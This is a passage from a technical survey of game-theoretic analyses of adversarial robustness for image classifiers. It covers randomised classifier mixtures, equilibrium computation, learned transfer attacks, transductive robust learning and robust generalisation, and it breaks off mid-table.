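An example from Meunier and colleagues shows the first case. Half of the data are negative examples at 0, and the rest are positive examples split equally between $-1$ and 1. The attack radius is 1. The two classifiers have scores $f_1(x)=-x-1/2$ and $f_2(x)=x-1/2$, and a score of zero counts as an error. The attacker moves the negative examples to $-1$ against $f_1$ and to 1 against $f_2$. Neither move makes both classifiers wrong, so a secret draw between them leaves half of the negative examples correctly classified. The draw doesn't help with the positive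 examples, because the attacker can move them all to 0, where both classifiers mislabel them.

| Classifier | Error rate without attack | Error rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ or $f_2$ alone | 1/4 | 1 |
| Equal mixture, secret draw | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Equal mixture, attacker learns the draw | 1/4 | 1 |
| Average of $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The average is the constant score $-1/2$, which labels everything negative. It does worse than the mixture when there is no attack, but better under attack. Its error rate under attack is 1/2, the lowest any classifier can reach on these data, so randomisation helps here only if the developer is limited to $f_1$ and $f_2$.

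In the triangle, by contrast, the mixture does better than any average of classifiers. An average is a single fixed classifier, so its 0-1 robust loss is at least 2/3, while the mixture achieves 1/2.

Cross-entropy is convex in a network's predicted probabilities, so by Jensen's inequality, averaging the networks' probabilities gives a cross-entropy no higher than the expected cross-entropy of drawing one network at random, whatever the attack. For developers who judge a defence by this loss, the only advantage of drawing over averaging is speed, because drawing runs one network per query instead of $K$.

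### Robust loss as a linear problem

A mixture's robust loss contains a separate maximum for every input, which makes it awkward to analyse. Meunier and colleagues rewrite it as a single maximum over distributions. Let $\mathcal Q_\varepsilon$ be the set of distributions that an attacker can produce from the data by moving each labelled input at most $\varepsilon$, at random if it likes, without changing the label. For a distribution $p$ over networks,

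$$R(p)=\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_{(x',y)\sim Q,\;\theta\sim p}\,L\big(C_\theta(x'),y\big).$$

The expectation is linear in $p$ and linear in $Q$. Earlier work on distributionally robust optimisation, which also takes a worst case over a set of distributions, usually limited only the average distance of the moves. Meunier and colleagues limit each move by giving moves within $\varepsilon$ zero cost and all others infinite cost.

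An attacker who knows the mixture gains nothing from moving inputs at random, since it can send each input to a point where the mixture's expected loss is highest. Random moves help when the attacker must commit first. In the example with $f_1$ and $f_2$, if the attacker always moves the negative examples to 1, the learner can reply with $f_1$ and reduce the error rate to 1/2. Sending each negative example to $-1$ or 1 with equal probability guarantees the attacker an error rate of at least 3/4.

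Their main theorem is that the duality gap is zero:

$$\inf_p\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\varepsilon}\mathbb E\,L=\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\varepsilon}\inf_p\mathbb E\,L.$$

The loss must be nonnegative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. Upper semicontinuity means that the loss can't suddenly drop at the limit of a converging sequence of inputs. Glicksberg's theorem required a continuous loss, whereas this theorem also covers the 0-1 loss for networks with continuous scores. The attacker always has an optimal strategy, but the classifier may have only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to the optimum, unless the parameter set is compact and the loss is also lower semicontinuous in the parameters. The 0-1 loss generally fails this last condition, but a finite set of networks always has an optimal mixture.

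The theorem holds for any data distribution, including one that puts weight $1/N$ on each training point. In that case it describes the sample game and implies nothing about new data.

### Finding the probabilities for a fixed set of networks

With the networks fixed, only the $K$ probabilities remain to be chosen. $R_N(\pi)$ is convex in them because it is an average of maxima of linear functions. Meunier and colleagues give two algorithms for minimising it.

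The first assumes an oracle, a procedure that finds the worst shifts for the current mixture. The algorithm starts with equal probabilities and repeats these steps:

1. Ask the oracle for the worst shifts.
2. Compute each network's average loss on the shifted points.
3. Lower each probability in proportion to that network's loss, then project the result back onto the set of valid probabilities.

Suppose $f_1$ has probability 0.8 and $f_2$ has 0.2. The attacker concentrates on $f_1$, and the losses are 1 for $f_1$ and 0.5 for $f_2$. Subtracting each loss times a step size of 0.4 leaves 0.4 and 0. The projection then adds 0.3 to each, so the new probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Further steps bring them close to one half each, where the loss is 3/4.

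If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the oracle's shifts give each network's loss to within $a$, the best mixture of $K$ networks found in $T$ rounds is within $2a+2\sqrt{K/T}$ of the optimum. With four networks and a perfect oracle ($a=0$), 6,400 rounds are needed to guarantee a mixture within 0.05 of the optimum. The oracle is the harder requirement, since finding the worst shifts is usually NP-hard.

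The second algorithm avoids the oracle by replacing each maximum with a soft maximum. It draws $m$ random points $u_{i1},\dots,u_{im}$ from the ball around training point $i$ and uses

$$\alpha\,\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\exp\Big(\frac1\alpha\sum_{k=1}^K\pi_k\,L\big(C_{\theta_k}(u_{ij}),y_i\big)\Big)\Big).$$

If the mixture's loss is 0.2 on half of the points and 0.8 on the other half, this expression is 0.54 for $\alpha=1$, close to the average, and 0.73 for $\alpha=0.1$, closer to the maximum. The new objective is smooth and convex in the probabilities, so the error of accelerated gradient descent after $T$ steps is of order $1/T^2$.

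The minimum of the smoothed objective differs from the equilibrium value, and the bounds on the difference are weak for images. For losses of at most 1, the bound on the error from the random points is of order $e^{1/\alpha}\sqrt{\log K/m}$, and $e^{1/\alpha}$ is about 22,000 at $\alpha=0.1$. The bound on the error from smoothing is $2\alpha\lvert\log c\rvert+b$, where $c$ is the smallest share of any ball taken up by shifts whose loss is within $b$ of the worst. If these shifts fill a cube half as wide as the ball in each of CIFAR10's 3,072 dimensions, $c=2^{-3072}$, and the bound at $\alpha=0.1$ is above 400 for a loss that can't exceed 1. The method is reasonable in two dimensions, where Meunier and colleagues tested it with ten random linear classifiers and 1,000 training points. The best mixture beat the best single classifier at every radius above 2.

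### Training the networks together

For CIFAR10, Meunier and colleagues use a heuristic that trains the $K$ networks as well as their mixture probabilities. At most steps, the algorithm picks one network at random, attacks a batch of images with ten iterations of projected gradient ascent against the whole mixture, and trains that network on the attacked images. At the other steps, it updates the probabilities. With $K=1$, this is standard adversarial training. No theorem guarantees that the heuristic finds an equilibrium.

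*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* proposes Fully Randomized Adversarial Training (FRAT) for networks with continuous parameters. The method also keeps a small set of networks with probabilities, and each round has three parts:

- Each network takes a gradient step on the attacked images.
- The algorithm multiplies each network's probability by $e^{-\eta'\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the network's loss on those images and $\eta'$ is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\eta'=1$, two equally likely networks with losses of 1 and 0.5 end up with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62.
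- The attacker draws new shifts at random and favours those with a high loss. It measures the loss against the average of all past mixtures, not only the latest one.

The random draw uses projected ascent with a little Gaussian noise at each step, so it takes about as much computation as an ordinary attack. In the image experiments, the attack used only the latest mixture, to save memory and time.

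The paper proves convergence for an idealised version in continuous time, with a distribution over all parameters instead of a few networks. After time $T$, the players' combined gain from deviating is of order $1/T$, up to logarithmic factors. To get this rate, the proof sets the speed at which individual networks move to order $1/T^2$. With a bounded slope, no network can then move further than order $1/T$ over the whole run. The convergence therefore comes from reweighting an initial distribution that already covers the entire parameter space. An algorithm that trains two to four networks by gradient descent works quite differently, so little about it follows from the theorem.

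In an experiment on 100 training points in the plane, methods that only reweighted 20 random linear classifiers did much worse and varied more between runs than methods that also trained the classifiers.

Both papers tested mixtures of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10. The table gives test accuracy on unaltered images and under a combination of two adaptive attacks that target the mixture. The 2023 figures for Meunier and colleagues' method come from a rerun in the FRAT paper. Boosted Adversarial Training is an earlier method by Pinot and colleagues.

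| Method | 2021 experiment, unaltered / attacked | 2023 experiment, unaltered / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 81.9% / 45.6% | 80.6% / 47.6% |
| Meunier and colleagues, 2 networks | 81.9% / 47.0% | 79.6% / 47.3% |
| Meunier and colleagues, 3 networks | 81.7% / 46.9% | 79.2% / 47.3% |
| Meunier and colleagues, 4 networks | 82.6% / 47.2% | 79.2% / 47.3% |
| Boosted Adversarial Training, 2 networks | not tested | 80.6% / 45.0% |
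| FRAT, 2 networks | not tested | 81.1% / 48.5% |
| FRAT, 3 networks | not tested | 81.1% / 48.9% |
| FRAT, 4 networks | not tested | 81.6% / 49.4% |

The mixtures beat a single network by 1.3 to 1.6 points in 2021 but fell 0.3 points short of it in the rerun. The 2021 figures are the better of two runs, and the experimenters chose the checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, so a gain of this size could easily come from chance. Training a mixture of two networks took about four times as much computation as standard training, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as much.

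FRAT's gain of 0.9 to 1.8 points looks more solid, since it grows with the number of networks and also appears on CIFAR100, where accuracy under attack rose from 23.2% to 25.5% with four networks. But four networks have four times as many parameters as one, and the table doesn't separate the effect of the extra parameters from that of the secret draw. A comparison with the average of the same four networks would help separate them. On CIFAR10, each iteration took between 2 and 4.4 times as long as in standard training.

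*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) combines randomisation with ensembles to defend against evasion attacks. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) studies a related problem in which people change their own data to obtain a favourable decision. It identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier beats the best deterministic one, and finds that learning a randomised classifier takes about as much data as learning an ordinary classifier without gaming. It also warns that existing rules may restrict randomised decisions in some fields. Its results don't transfer directly to attacks on images, because the people in this problem want a particular label rather than any error.

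### Why alternating best replies can cycle

A natural way to look for an equilibrium is to let the players take turns, each playing the best response to the other's last move. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, show that this can fail even when a pure equilibrium exists.

The classifier in their model is the sign of $w\cdot x$, and the label $y$ is $-1$ or 1. Feature $i$ has mean $y\mu_i$, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The attacker can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$. A feature is robust if $\lvert\mu_i\rvert>\varepsilon$ and non-robust otherwise, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average connection with the label. The payoff is

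$$\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)\big]+\frac c2\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where the second term penalises large weights.

The worst shift against $w$ is $-y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which pushes every example of a class in the same direction. Take a non-robust feature with $\mu=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$. If its weight is positive, the attacker moves its mean in the positive class from 0.01 to $-0.01$, and the classifier's best reply is a weight of zero or less. If the new weight is negative, the attacker moves the mean to 0.03, and the weight can't stay negative either. With enough non-robust features and a large enough penalty on the weights, the classifier keeps relying on such features in every round, and Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never converge.

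At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts each robust feature by the full $\varepsilon$ but each non-robust feature by exactly $-y\mu_i$. The non-robust features then have mean zero in both classes and carry no information about the label. Since weights incur a penalty, the classifier's best reply gives them zero weight. Shifting them therefore has no effect on the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change its move. Balcan and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium has this same classifier.

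The existence of a pure equilibrium means that $V_{\text{lead}}=V_{\text{maxmin}}$ in this game, so the order of moves makes no difference to the value. It makes a great difference to the computation. A developer who moves first and anticipates the reply can substitute the worst shift into the payoff and minimise

$$\mathbb E\big[\max\big(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1\big)\big]+\frac c2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

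$\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This problem is convex, and its solution also gives non-robust features zero weight.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two procedures on 10,000 synthetic training examples with many non-robust features and one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time. The alternating procedure reached 100% accuracy on unaltered test data and 0% under attack, while the direct procedure reached 70% on both. On the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST with $\varepsilon=64/255$, a linear classifier had about 20% accuracy under attack after ten rounds of the alternating procedure, compared with about 80% for the direct one. Each round consisted of five gradient steps on the weights.

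With one gradient step per round, the two procedures performed about equally well. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but it follows from the formulas. The gradient of $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and the alternating procedure uses the same term right after computing the attack. The procedures differ only when the classifier takes further steps against an outdated attack. A second step lowered the alternating procedure's accuracy by about ten points. Standard adversarial training normally takes one step per attack, so these results are mainly a warning against training for long on stored adversarial examples.

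All the theorems assume that both players know the distribution, and only the experiments use finite data. In the synthetic experiment, sampling error hardly affects which features count as robust. The non-robust features have a standard deviation of 0.01, so a mean over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 0.0001, far below the distance of 0.01 between $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$. But features that are independent in the population are slightly correlated in any sample. A classifier can use these correlations to cancel noise in other features, so the proof that non-robust features get exactly zero weight doesn't carry over to the sample game.

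### Fast-gradient attacks and random shifts

In Pal and Vidal's *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, the defender chooses a shift to the input rather than a network. A two-class score $f$ is given, and its sign is by definition the correct label. Both players add a shift of length at most $\varepsilon$ to the input. The attacker's shift can depend on the input, while the defender has to use the same shift $v$ for every input but may draw it at random. The attacker wins if the two shifts together change the label.

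Pal and Vidal assume that the decision boundary is flat near every input, so that a linear approximation of $f$ is enough to decide who wins. The only thing that matters is then how far the input moves along the gradient of $f$. The attacker's best choice is the fast gradient method, which moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ straight towards the boundary:

$$a(x)=-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert}.$$

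This is the best shift whatever the defender does. The label of $x$ survives if

$$\mathrm{sign}(f(x))\big(f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot v\big)\ge\varepsilon\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert.$$

Let $\varphi(v)$ be the share of inputs for which this holds. The defender draws at random from the shifts that maximise $\varphi$. This strategy and the fast-gradient attack form a Nash equilibrium.

For example, let $f(x)=x$ and $\varepsilon=1$, with positive inputs at 0.5 and negative inputs at $-1.6$. Without a defence, the attacker can move the positive inputs to $-0.5$, where they are misclassified. If the defender adds 0.55 to every input, the attacker can bring the positive inputs down only to 0.05 and the negative ones up only to $-0.05$, so all of them are still classified correctly. The defence has the same effect as moving the classifier's threshold from 0 to $-0.55$.

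Pal and Vidal describe their defence as a form of randomised smoothing, but their defender draws a single shift at random. Ordinary smoothing instead averages a classifier's answers over random noise, $g(x)=\mathbb E[f(z)]$ with $z$ drawn from a distribution centred at $x$ (*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, 2026). It then compares the average with a threshold, so the ideal smoothed classifier is deterministic. Pal and Vidal note that any one of the best shifts does equally well, so their defender doesn't need to randomise either. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium and offers no evidence that randomness improves robustness.

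Computing $\varphi$ requires the true distribution. With $n$ sample points, the defender can instead maximise $\varphi_n(v)$, the share of those points whose labels survive. This share changes only in jumps as $v$ varies, so gradients are of no use. Pal and Vidal replace each jump with a short slope and use projected gradient steps. They applied this method to small convolutional networks for every pair of classes in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The table gives average accuracy for the linearised networks, so the results test the method under its own assumption and don't measure the robustness of the original networks.

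| Attack | Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fast gradient | None | 53.3% | 47.4% |
| Fast gradient | Computed shift | 71.2% | 67.4% |
| Projected gradient | None | 71.9% | 74.7% |
| Projected gradient | Computed shift | 94.0% | 90.3% |

Let $v^*$ be the best shift for the distribution and $v_n^*$ the best shift for the sample. If the optimisation over the sample is exact,

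$$\varphi(v^*)-\varphi(v_n^*)\;\le\;2\max_v\big|\varphi_n(v)-\varphi(v)\big|.$$

To bound the right-hand side, Pal and Vidal count how many different groups of sample points a shift can protect. Each point contributes one flat surface that divides the space of shifts into those that protect it and those that don't. In $m$ dimensions, $n$ such surfaces create at most about $n^m$ regions, and all the shifts in a region protect the same points. Standard results from learning theory then give

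$$\mathbb E\max_v\big|\varphi_n(v)-\varphi(v)\big|\;\le\;4\sqrt{\frac{m\log n}{n}}.$$

For a fixed dimension, the expected shortfall of the sample defence therefore falls at a rate of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and at that dimension the bound on the shortfall, $8\sqrt{m\log n/n}$, stays above 1 until $n$ reaches about 670,000, but two digits have only about 12,000 training images between them. Pal and Vidal observed faster convergence in their experiments and expect a finer analysis to improve the bound. The bound also requires that $f$ doesn't depend on the $n$ points, so a developer who computes the shift from the network's training images can't rely on the bound and would need to set aside a separate sample.

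## The maxmin game: the attacker commits first

In the maxmin version of the sample game, the attacker commits to its $N$ shifts before the classifier trains. Each training point keeps its label but may move by up to $\varepsilon$. The classifier then trains on the shifted set, so the attacker's equilibrium strategy is to choose the shifts that make the classifier's lowest achievable loss as high as possible.

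### The hardest training set

*Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) defines the $\mathcal F$-entropy of a data distribution as the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in the class $\mathcal F$ can reach on it. When the loss is cross-entropy, the attacker in the maxmin game looks for the shifted data with the highest $\mathcal F$-entropy. Enlarging $\mathcal F$ never raises the $\mathcal F$-entropy of a distribution, because the old classifiers are still available. The best attack also depends on $\mathcal F$. On two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label, the best attack on linear classifiers moved each crescent as a block, while the best attack on classifiers with polynomial features pushed the tips of the crescents towards each other.

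At equilibrium, the attacker is guaranteed that every classifier in the class has a loss of at least $V_{\text{maxmin}}$ on the shifted set. The classifier chosen in response has no similar guarantee against other attacks. Suppose the training set has a negative point at 0 and a positive point at 1, the attack radius is 0.6, and the classifier labels an input positive if it exceeds a threshold $t$. The attacker can move both points to 0.5, where every threshold misclassifies exactly one of them. No attack can force a higher 0-1 loss, because a classifier that gives every input the same label always gets one point right, so $V_{\text{maxmin}}=1/2$.

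All thresholds are equally good replies to this attack, so training might return $t=0.5$. An attacker who then adapts can move the negative point to 0.6 and the positive point to 0.4, and the classifier gets both wrong. A threshold of 2, which labels every reachable input negative, would have kept the loss at 1/2. The three equilibrium values are all 1/2 in this example, so the trained classifier can be vulnerable to an adaptive attacker even when the order of moves doesn't affect the value. If $V_{\text{lead}}$ is larger than $V_{\text{maxmin}}$, the loss must rise by at least the difference when the attacker adapts optimally, because no classifier has a robust loss below $V_{\text{lead}}$.

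Retraining against the new attack doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) repeatedly alternated between generating attacks and retraining the classifier. Each defence could work very well against the attack just before it but not necessarily against earlier ones, and the same was true of each attack against the defences.

### Is the equilibrium a universal attack?

Gao and colleagues call the maxmin equilibrium the optimal universal attack for networks of a given structure. They say it gives the best shift for any input from the distribution $\mathcal D$ and against every network in the class. Their definitions don't support this, because an attack in their sample game is a list of $N$ shifted training points and so contains no shift for a new input.

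Even on the training points, the equilibrium attack need not be the best one against a particular network. In the two-point example, moving both points to 0.5 gives the classifier with $t=0.5$ a loss of 1/2, while the attack adapted to that classifier gives it a loss of 1. The equilibrium attack maximises the smallest loss that any classifier can achieve against it, which is a weaker property than maximising every classifier's loss.

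An attacker could try to extend the list by giving each new input the shift of the nearest training point with the same label. In the triangle example with one training point per corner, these copied shifts guarantee a loss of only 1/3 on new data spread equally over the corners, while the random shifts from the simultaneous game guarantee 1/2. An optimal attack on the population exists if random shifts are allowed (see the section on players' choices), but solving the sample game doesn't provide it.

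To attack new data, an attacker needs a rule $g$ that computes a shift from any labelled input. Testing $g$ on a fresh sample requires finding the lowest loss that any classifier in the class can reach on the shifted points. If the attacker fixes $g$ before drawing the sample, this lowest loss understates on average the loss that $g$ can force on the population, for the same reason that the sample $V_{\text{lead}}$ is too low. This may not hold on the sample used to choose $g$, because the attacker picked $g$ for its high value there. Training a network gives only an upper bound on the lowest loss, so poor training can make an attack look more powerful than it is.

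### Learning an attack rule against unknown models

Bose and colleagues train a neural network to be such a rule. In their NoBox setting, the attacker has no access to the target model and can't even query it. The attacker knows a class $\mathcal F$ that contains the target, such as all networks of one architecture. It also has the examples it wants to alter and a reference data set similar to the target's training data.

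Their generator $g$ takes an input $x$, its label $y$ and random noise $z$, and returns an altered input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. It trains against a representative classifier $f$ from $\mathcal F$:

$$\max_g\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;\mathbb E\big[L(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

The first term is the payoff of the maxmin game with random shifts. The second rewards the classifier for doing well on unaltered reference data, as a real target probably would. Bose and colleagues found that the strongest attacks required a positive $\lambda$. A positive $\lambda$ changes the game because the classifier that the generator trains against no longer learns only from the generator's output.

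They prove that the maximum and minimum can be swapped under four conditions:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output.
- The distance that limits the shifts is convex.
- The generator can be any measurable function that respects this limit.
- The class $\mathcal F$ is convex, so that averaging the outputs of two of its classifiers gives another member.

Under these conditions, the best attack on the whole class and the most robust classifier form an equilibrium. The last condition holds for the class of all measurable functions and for linear classifiers with fixed features. It generally fails for networks with a fixed architecture, because representing the average of two such networks may require a larger one. Bose and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that networks can approximate the equilibrium because they are flexible and form an "almost convex" set. They leave open whether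 gradient training converges to the equilibrium.

For logistic regression without the second term, the optimal rule has the same form as the worst shift in Balcan and colleagues' linear model. If the weights $w^*$ minimise the robust loss and none of them is zero, the rule is

$$g^*(x,y)=x-y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w^*).$$

Near $w^*$, the robust loss equals the loss against this fixed attack, which is convex, so $w^*$ is also the best reply to the attack. The rule also applies to new inputs, and it depends on the training data only through the sign of each weight. An attacker who estimates those signs well therefore comes close to the optimal attack on the population, which a list of $N$ separate shifts does not help the attacker do.

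In 2022, Gao and colleagues return to the NoBox setting and state that their maxmin equilibrium solves it for networks with a fixed structure. This claim is more reasonable than the one about the whole distribution, because a NoBox attacker already holds the examples it wants to alter. If those examples are the $N$ points of the sample game, the attacker needs only a list of shifts. But the list is optimal only among fixed lists, and an attacker who can randomise can guarantee $V_{\text{sim}}$, which may be higher than $V_{\text{maxmin}}$.

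### How well the learned attacks transfer

Bose and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03125 on CIFAR10. In the first test, the attackers knew the target's architecture but not its exact training data. They had a classifier trained on one part of the data and used new images to attack classifiers trained on other parts. The generator succeeded on 89.5% of MNIST images, the same as Input Diversity, the best earlier method. On CIFAR10, it succeeded on 87.0%, compared with 84.0% for Input Diversity and 60.5% or less for the other methods. So the generator generalises to new images, but its advantage over Input Diversity is small in this test.

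The advantage was larger when the attackers knew the training data but not the architecture. They prepared the attack on one source network and tested it on five architectures, including the source's own. The following figures are the reported CIFAR10 error rates averaged over the five.

| Source network | Input Diversity | Adversarial Example Games |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 90.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 92.4% |
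| VGG-16 | 62.7% | 92.5% |

The average error rate without an attack was 10.4%.

Adversarially trained targets were much harder to fool. The generator raised the error rate of a public CIFAR10 network trained by Mądry's group from 12.9% to 21.6%, and the best earlier method raised it to 17.2%. Both rates are far below the 54% that Mądry and colleagues measured for an attack with full access to their network. Networks trained on attacks prepared for other models had error rates between 41.4% and 52.2% against the generator.

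None of these experiments measures the maxmin value. The targets were already trained before they were tested on the generator's images, whereas the classifier in the maxmin game trains on the attack before it is tested. A high error rate therefore shows that an attack transfers well to existing models, but not that a classifier trained on the altered images would still often misclassify them.

### When the learner sees the altered test inputs

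A defender can also move second at test time. In transductive learning, the learner receives the training data and a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs, and has to label only that batch. A mail provider that collects a day's messages before sorting them could work this way. In *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) let an attacker alter the test inputs before the learner sees them. The attacker knows the learning algorithm, the training data and the correct test labels.

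In the maxmin game, the classifier trains on the shifted points with their labels, and its errors are counted on those same points. The transductive learner, by contrast, sees the shifted test inputs without labels, so it still has to generalise from the training data.

The guarantee depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the hypothesis class, a measure of how flexible the class is. For two labels, it is the size $d$ of the largest set of points that the class can label in all $2^d$ possible ways. For example, classifiers that label numbers above a threshold positive and the rest negative have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they cannot label the smaller one positive and the larger one negative.

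Montasser and colleagues' learner looks for a classifier in the class that meets two requirements:

1. It gives the correct label throughout the $\varepsilon$-ball around each training point.
2. It gives a single label, right or wrong, throughout the $\varepsilon$-ball around each altered test input.

The original test input lies in a ball of the second kind, so the classifier gives the original and altered versions the same label and makes the same errors on both. Since the originals come from the same distribution as the training data, a standard generalization argument applies.

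With $N$ training and $N$ test inputs, that argument starts from all $2N$ originals and divides them at random into the two halves. A class of VC dimension $d$ can label them in at most about $(2N)^d$ ways. If a labelling has at least $\alpha N$ errors, the chance that they all fall in the test half is at most $2^{-\alpha N}$. Setting $(2N)^d\,2^{-\alpha N}=\delta$ gives the bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$, whatever shifts the attacker chooses,

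$$\text{share of test inputs mislabelled}\;\le\;\frac{d\log_2(2N)+\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

For $d=10$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is 1.5%. The learner also tolerates shifts of up to $\varepsilon$ in the training inputs, because its first requirement covers every possible original input.

### The price of the doubled radius

This bound assumes that some classifier in the class has zero robust error at radius $2\varepsilon$, although the attacker can move inputs by only $\varepsilon$. The altered input can be $\varepsilon$ away from the original, and the learner wants a constant label for another $\varepsilon$ around it. Let $R^*_{2\varepsilon}$ be the lowest population robust error rate in the class at the doubled radius. If it isn't zero, the bound becomes

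$$2R^*_{2\varepsilon}+O\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\Big).$$

The factor of 2 arises because the learner can fail on an altered input in two ways. It can mislabel the original, or it can give the original and altered versions different labels. Each contributes at most $R^*_{2\varepsilon}$, apart from sampling error.

Doubling the radius can make the guarantee vacuous. Suppose half of all inputs are negative and lie at 0, the other half are positive and lie at 1, and $\varepsilon=0.3$. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly under any attack of radius 0.3. At radius 0.6, the balls around 0 and 1 overlap, so $R^*_{0.6}=1/2$ and the bound is at least 1. The learner can also fail in practice. If the attacker moves the test inputs to 0.3 and 0.7, the learner may choose a classifier that labels everything negative.

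Yang and colleagues measured the distances between differently labelled training images, leaving out a few exceptional ones. At twice the usual attack radius, the balls around these images don't overlap in MNIST, CIFAR10 or Restricted ImageNet, but some do in SVHN. A network of fixed size may do much worse at the doubled radius than one would expect from these distances.

### What comes from moving second

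Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, show that a learner that commits to a classifier before the attack can achieve error of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/N$ if the best robust error at radius $\varepsilon$ is zero. Both train many robust classifiers on random subsets or resamples of the data and combine them by voting. In 2021 the transductive bound looked like strong evidence that moving second helps, because the best known bound for a committed learner was exponential in the VC dimension. The 2026 results removed this difference between the bounds.

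| | Sees altered test inputs, 2021 | Commits first, earlier bound | Commits first, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier's robust error must be zero at radius | $2\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Dependence of the error bound on $d$ | linear | up to exponential | linear |
| Can use a single classifier from the class | yes | not always | not always |
| Proven to tolerate altered training inputs | yes | no | no |

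So the exponential gap came from the proofs available in 2021, not from the order of play. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) gave bounds at the doubled radius that still depended on the number of input dimensions for committed learners, but not for transductive ones, and left open whether that dependence could be removed. Montasser's theorem removes it without doubling the radius. His thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), had left open whether committed learners could match the transductive guarantees at the doubled radius. We now know that they can when the training data is clean.

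The new results also improve what a learner that moves second can achieve, since it can ignore the test batch and apply a committed classifier. It then competes with the best robust error at $\varepsilon$, a guarantee that Montasser and colleagues had listed as an open problem. The older bound can still be smaller when its stronger assumption holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof gives an expected error of at most $60d/N$ for their basic voting rule, or 6% in the example with $d=10$ and $N=10{,}000$.

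One advantage of seeing the test inputs is that the transductive learner can choose a single classifier from the class, because its choice only has to work on that batch. For some classes of VC dimension 1, no committed learner restricted to classifiers in the class can succeed, even if one of them has zero robust error at $2\varepsilon$. A committed learner has to combine several of them, which can take a lot of computation. Montasser proves that a learner that relies on a procedure for minimising robust training error may have to call that procedure about $2^{d+1}$ times in the worst case, however much data it has. For linear classifiers, a number of calls proportional to $d$ is enough, apart from a term for the desired confidence.

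With a batch of one, moving second gives the learner no statistical advantage, because a fixed algorithm that uses the training data to label one altered input is already a classifier, and the attacker can work out its label for every possible shift. With a larger batch, the attacker has to choose all the shifts together, and the learner can use each altered input when it labels the others.

This is also why the transductive guarantee is weaker against an attacker who cares about one particular input. The bound limits how many inputs the attacker can get mislabelled at once, but the attacker might still be able to get any single input mislabelled by arranging the rest of the batch around it. With a committed classifier, inputs that can be mislabelled individually can also be mislabelled together, because shifting one input doesn't affect the labels of the others.

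## How much robustness on the training set carries over to new data

Adversarial training can leave a network far more robust on its training set than on new data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes a CIFAR10 network with about 96% adversarial accuracy on training images but only 47% on test images. The network trained in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had the same adversarial accuracy on test images and labelled about 87% of them correctly when they were unaltered, so most of its failures on new images appear only under attack. On MNIST, the same training method gave around 90% adversarial accuracy, with a relatively small difference between training and test images.

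### Splitting the loss on new data

Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained network and $V_{\text{lead}}$ the leader-follower value of the sample game. The robust loss on new data is then

$$R_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{V_{\text{lead}}}_{\text{sample value}}+\underbrace{R_N(\hat\theta)-V_{\text{lead}}}_{\text{optimisation error}}+\underbrace{R_{\mathcal D}(\hat\theta)-R_N(\hat\theta)}_{\text{generalisation gap}}.$$

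In Yin and colleagues' example, if the loss is the error rate, the sample value and the optimisation error add up to about 4%, and the generalisation gap is about 49 percentage points. If the gap stayed the same, a perfect optimiser could lower the error on new images by at most about 4 points.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) use a similar split to compare a trained classifier with the best one for the population. The expected difference is at most the optimisation error plus the gap, because the sample value is on average no higher than the population value.

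The table shows which terms an exact equilibrium of each sample game controls.

| Game | What the equilibrium fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
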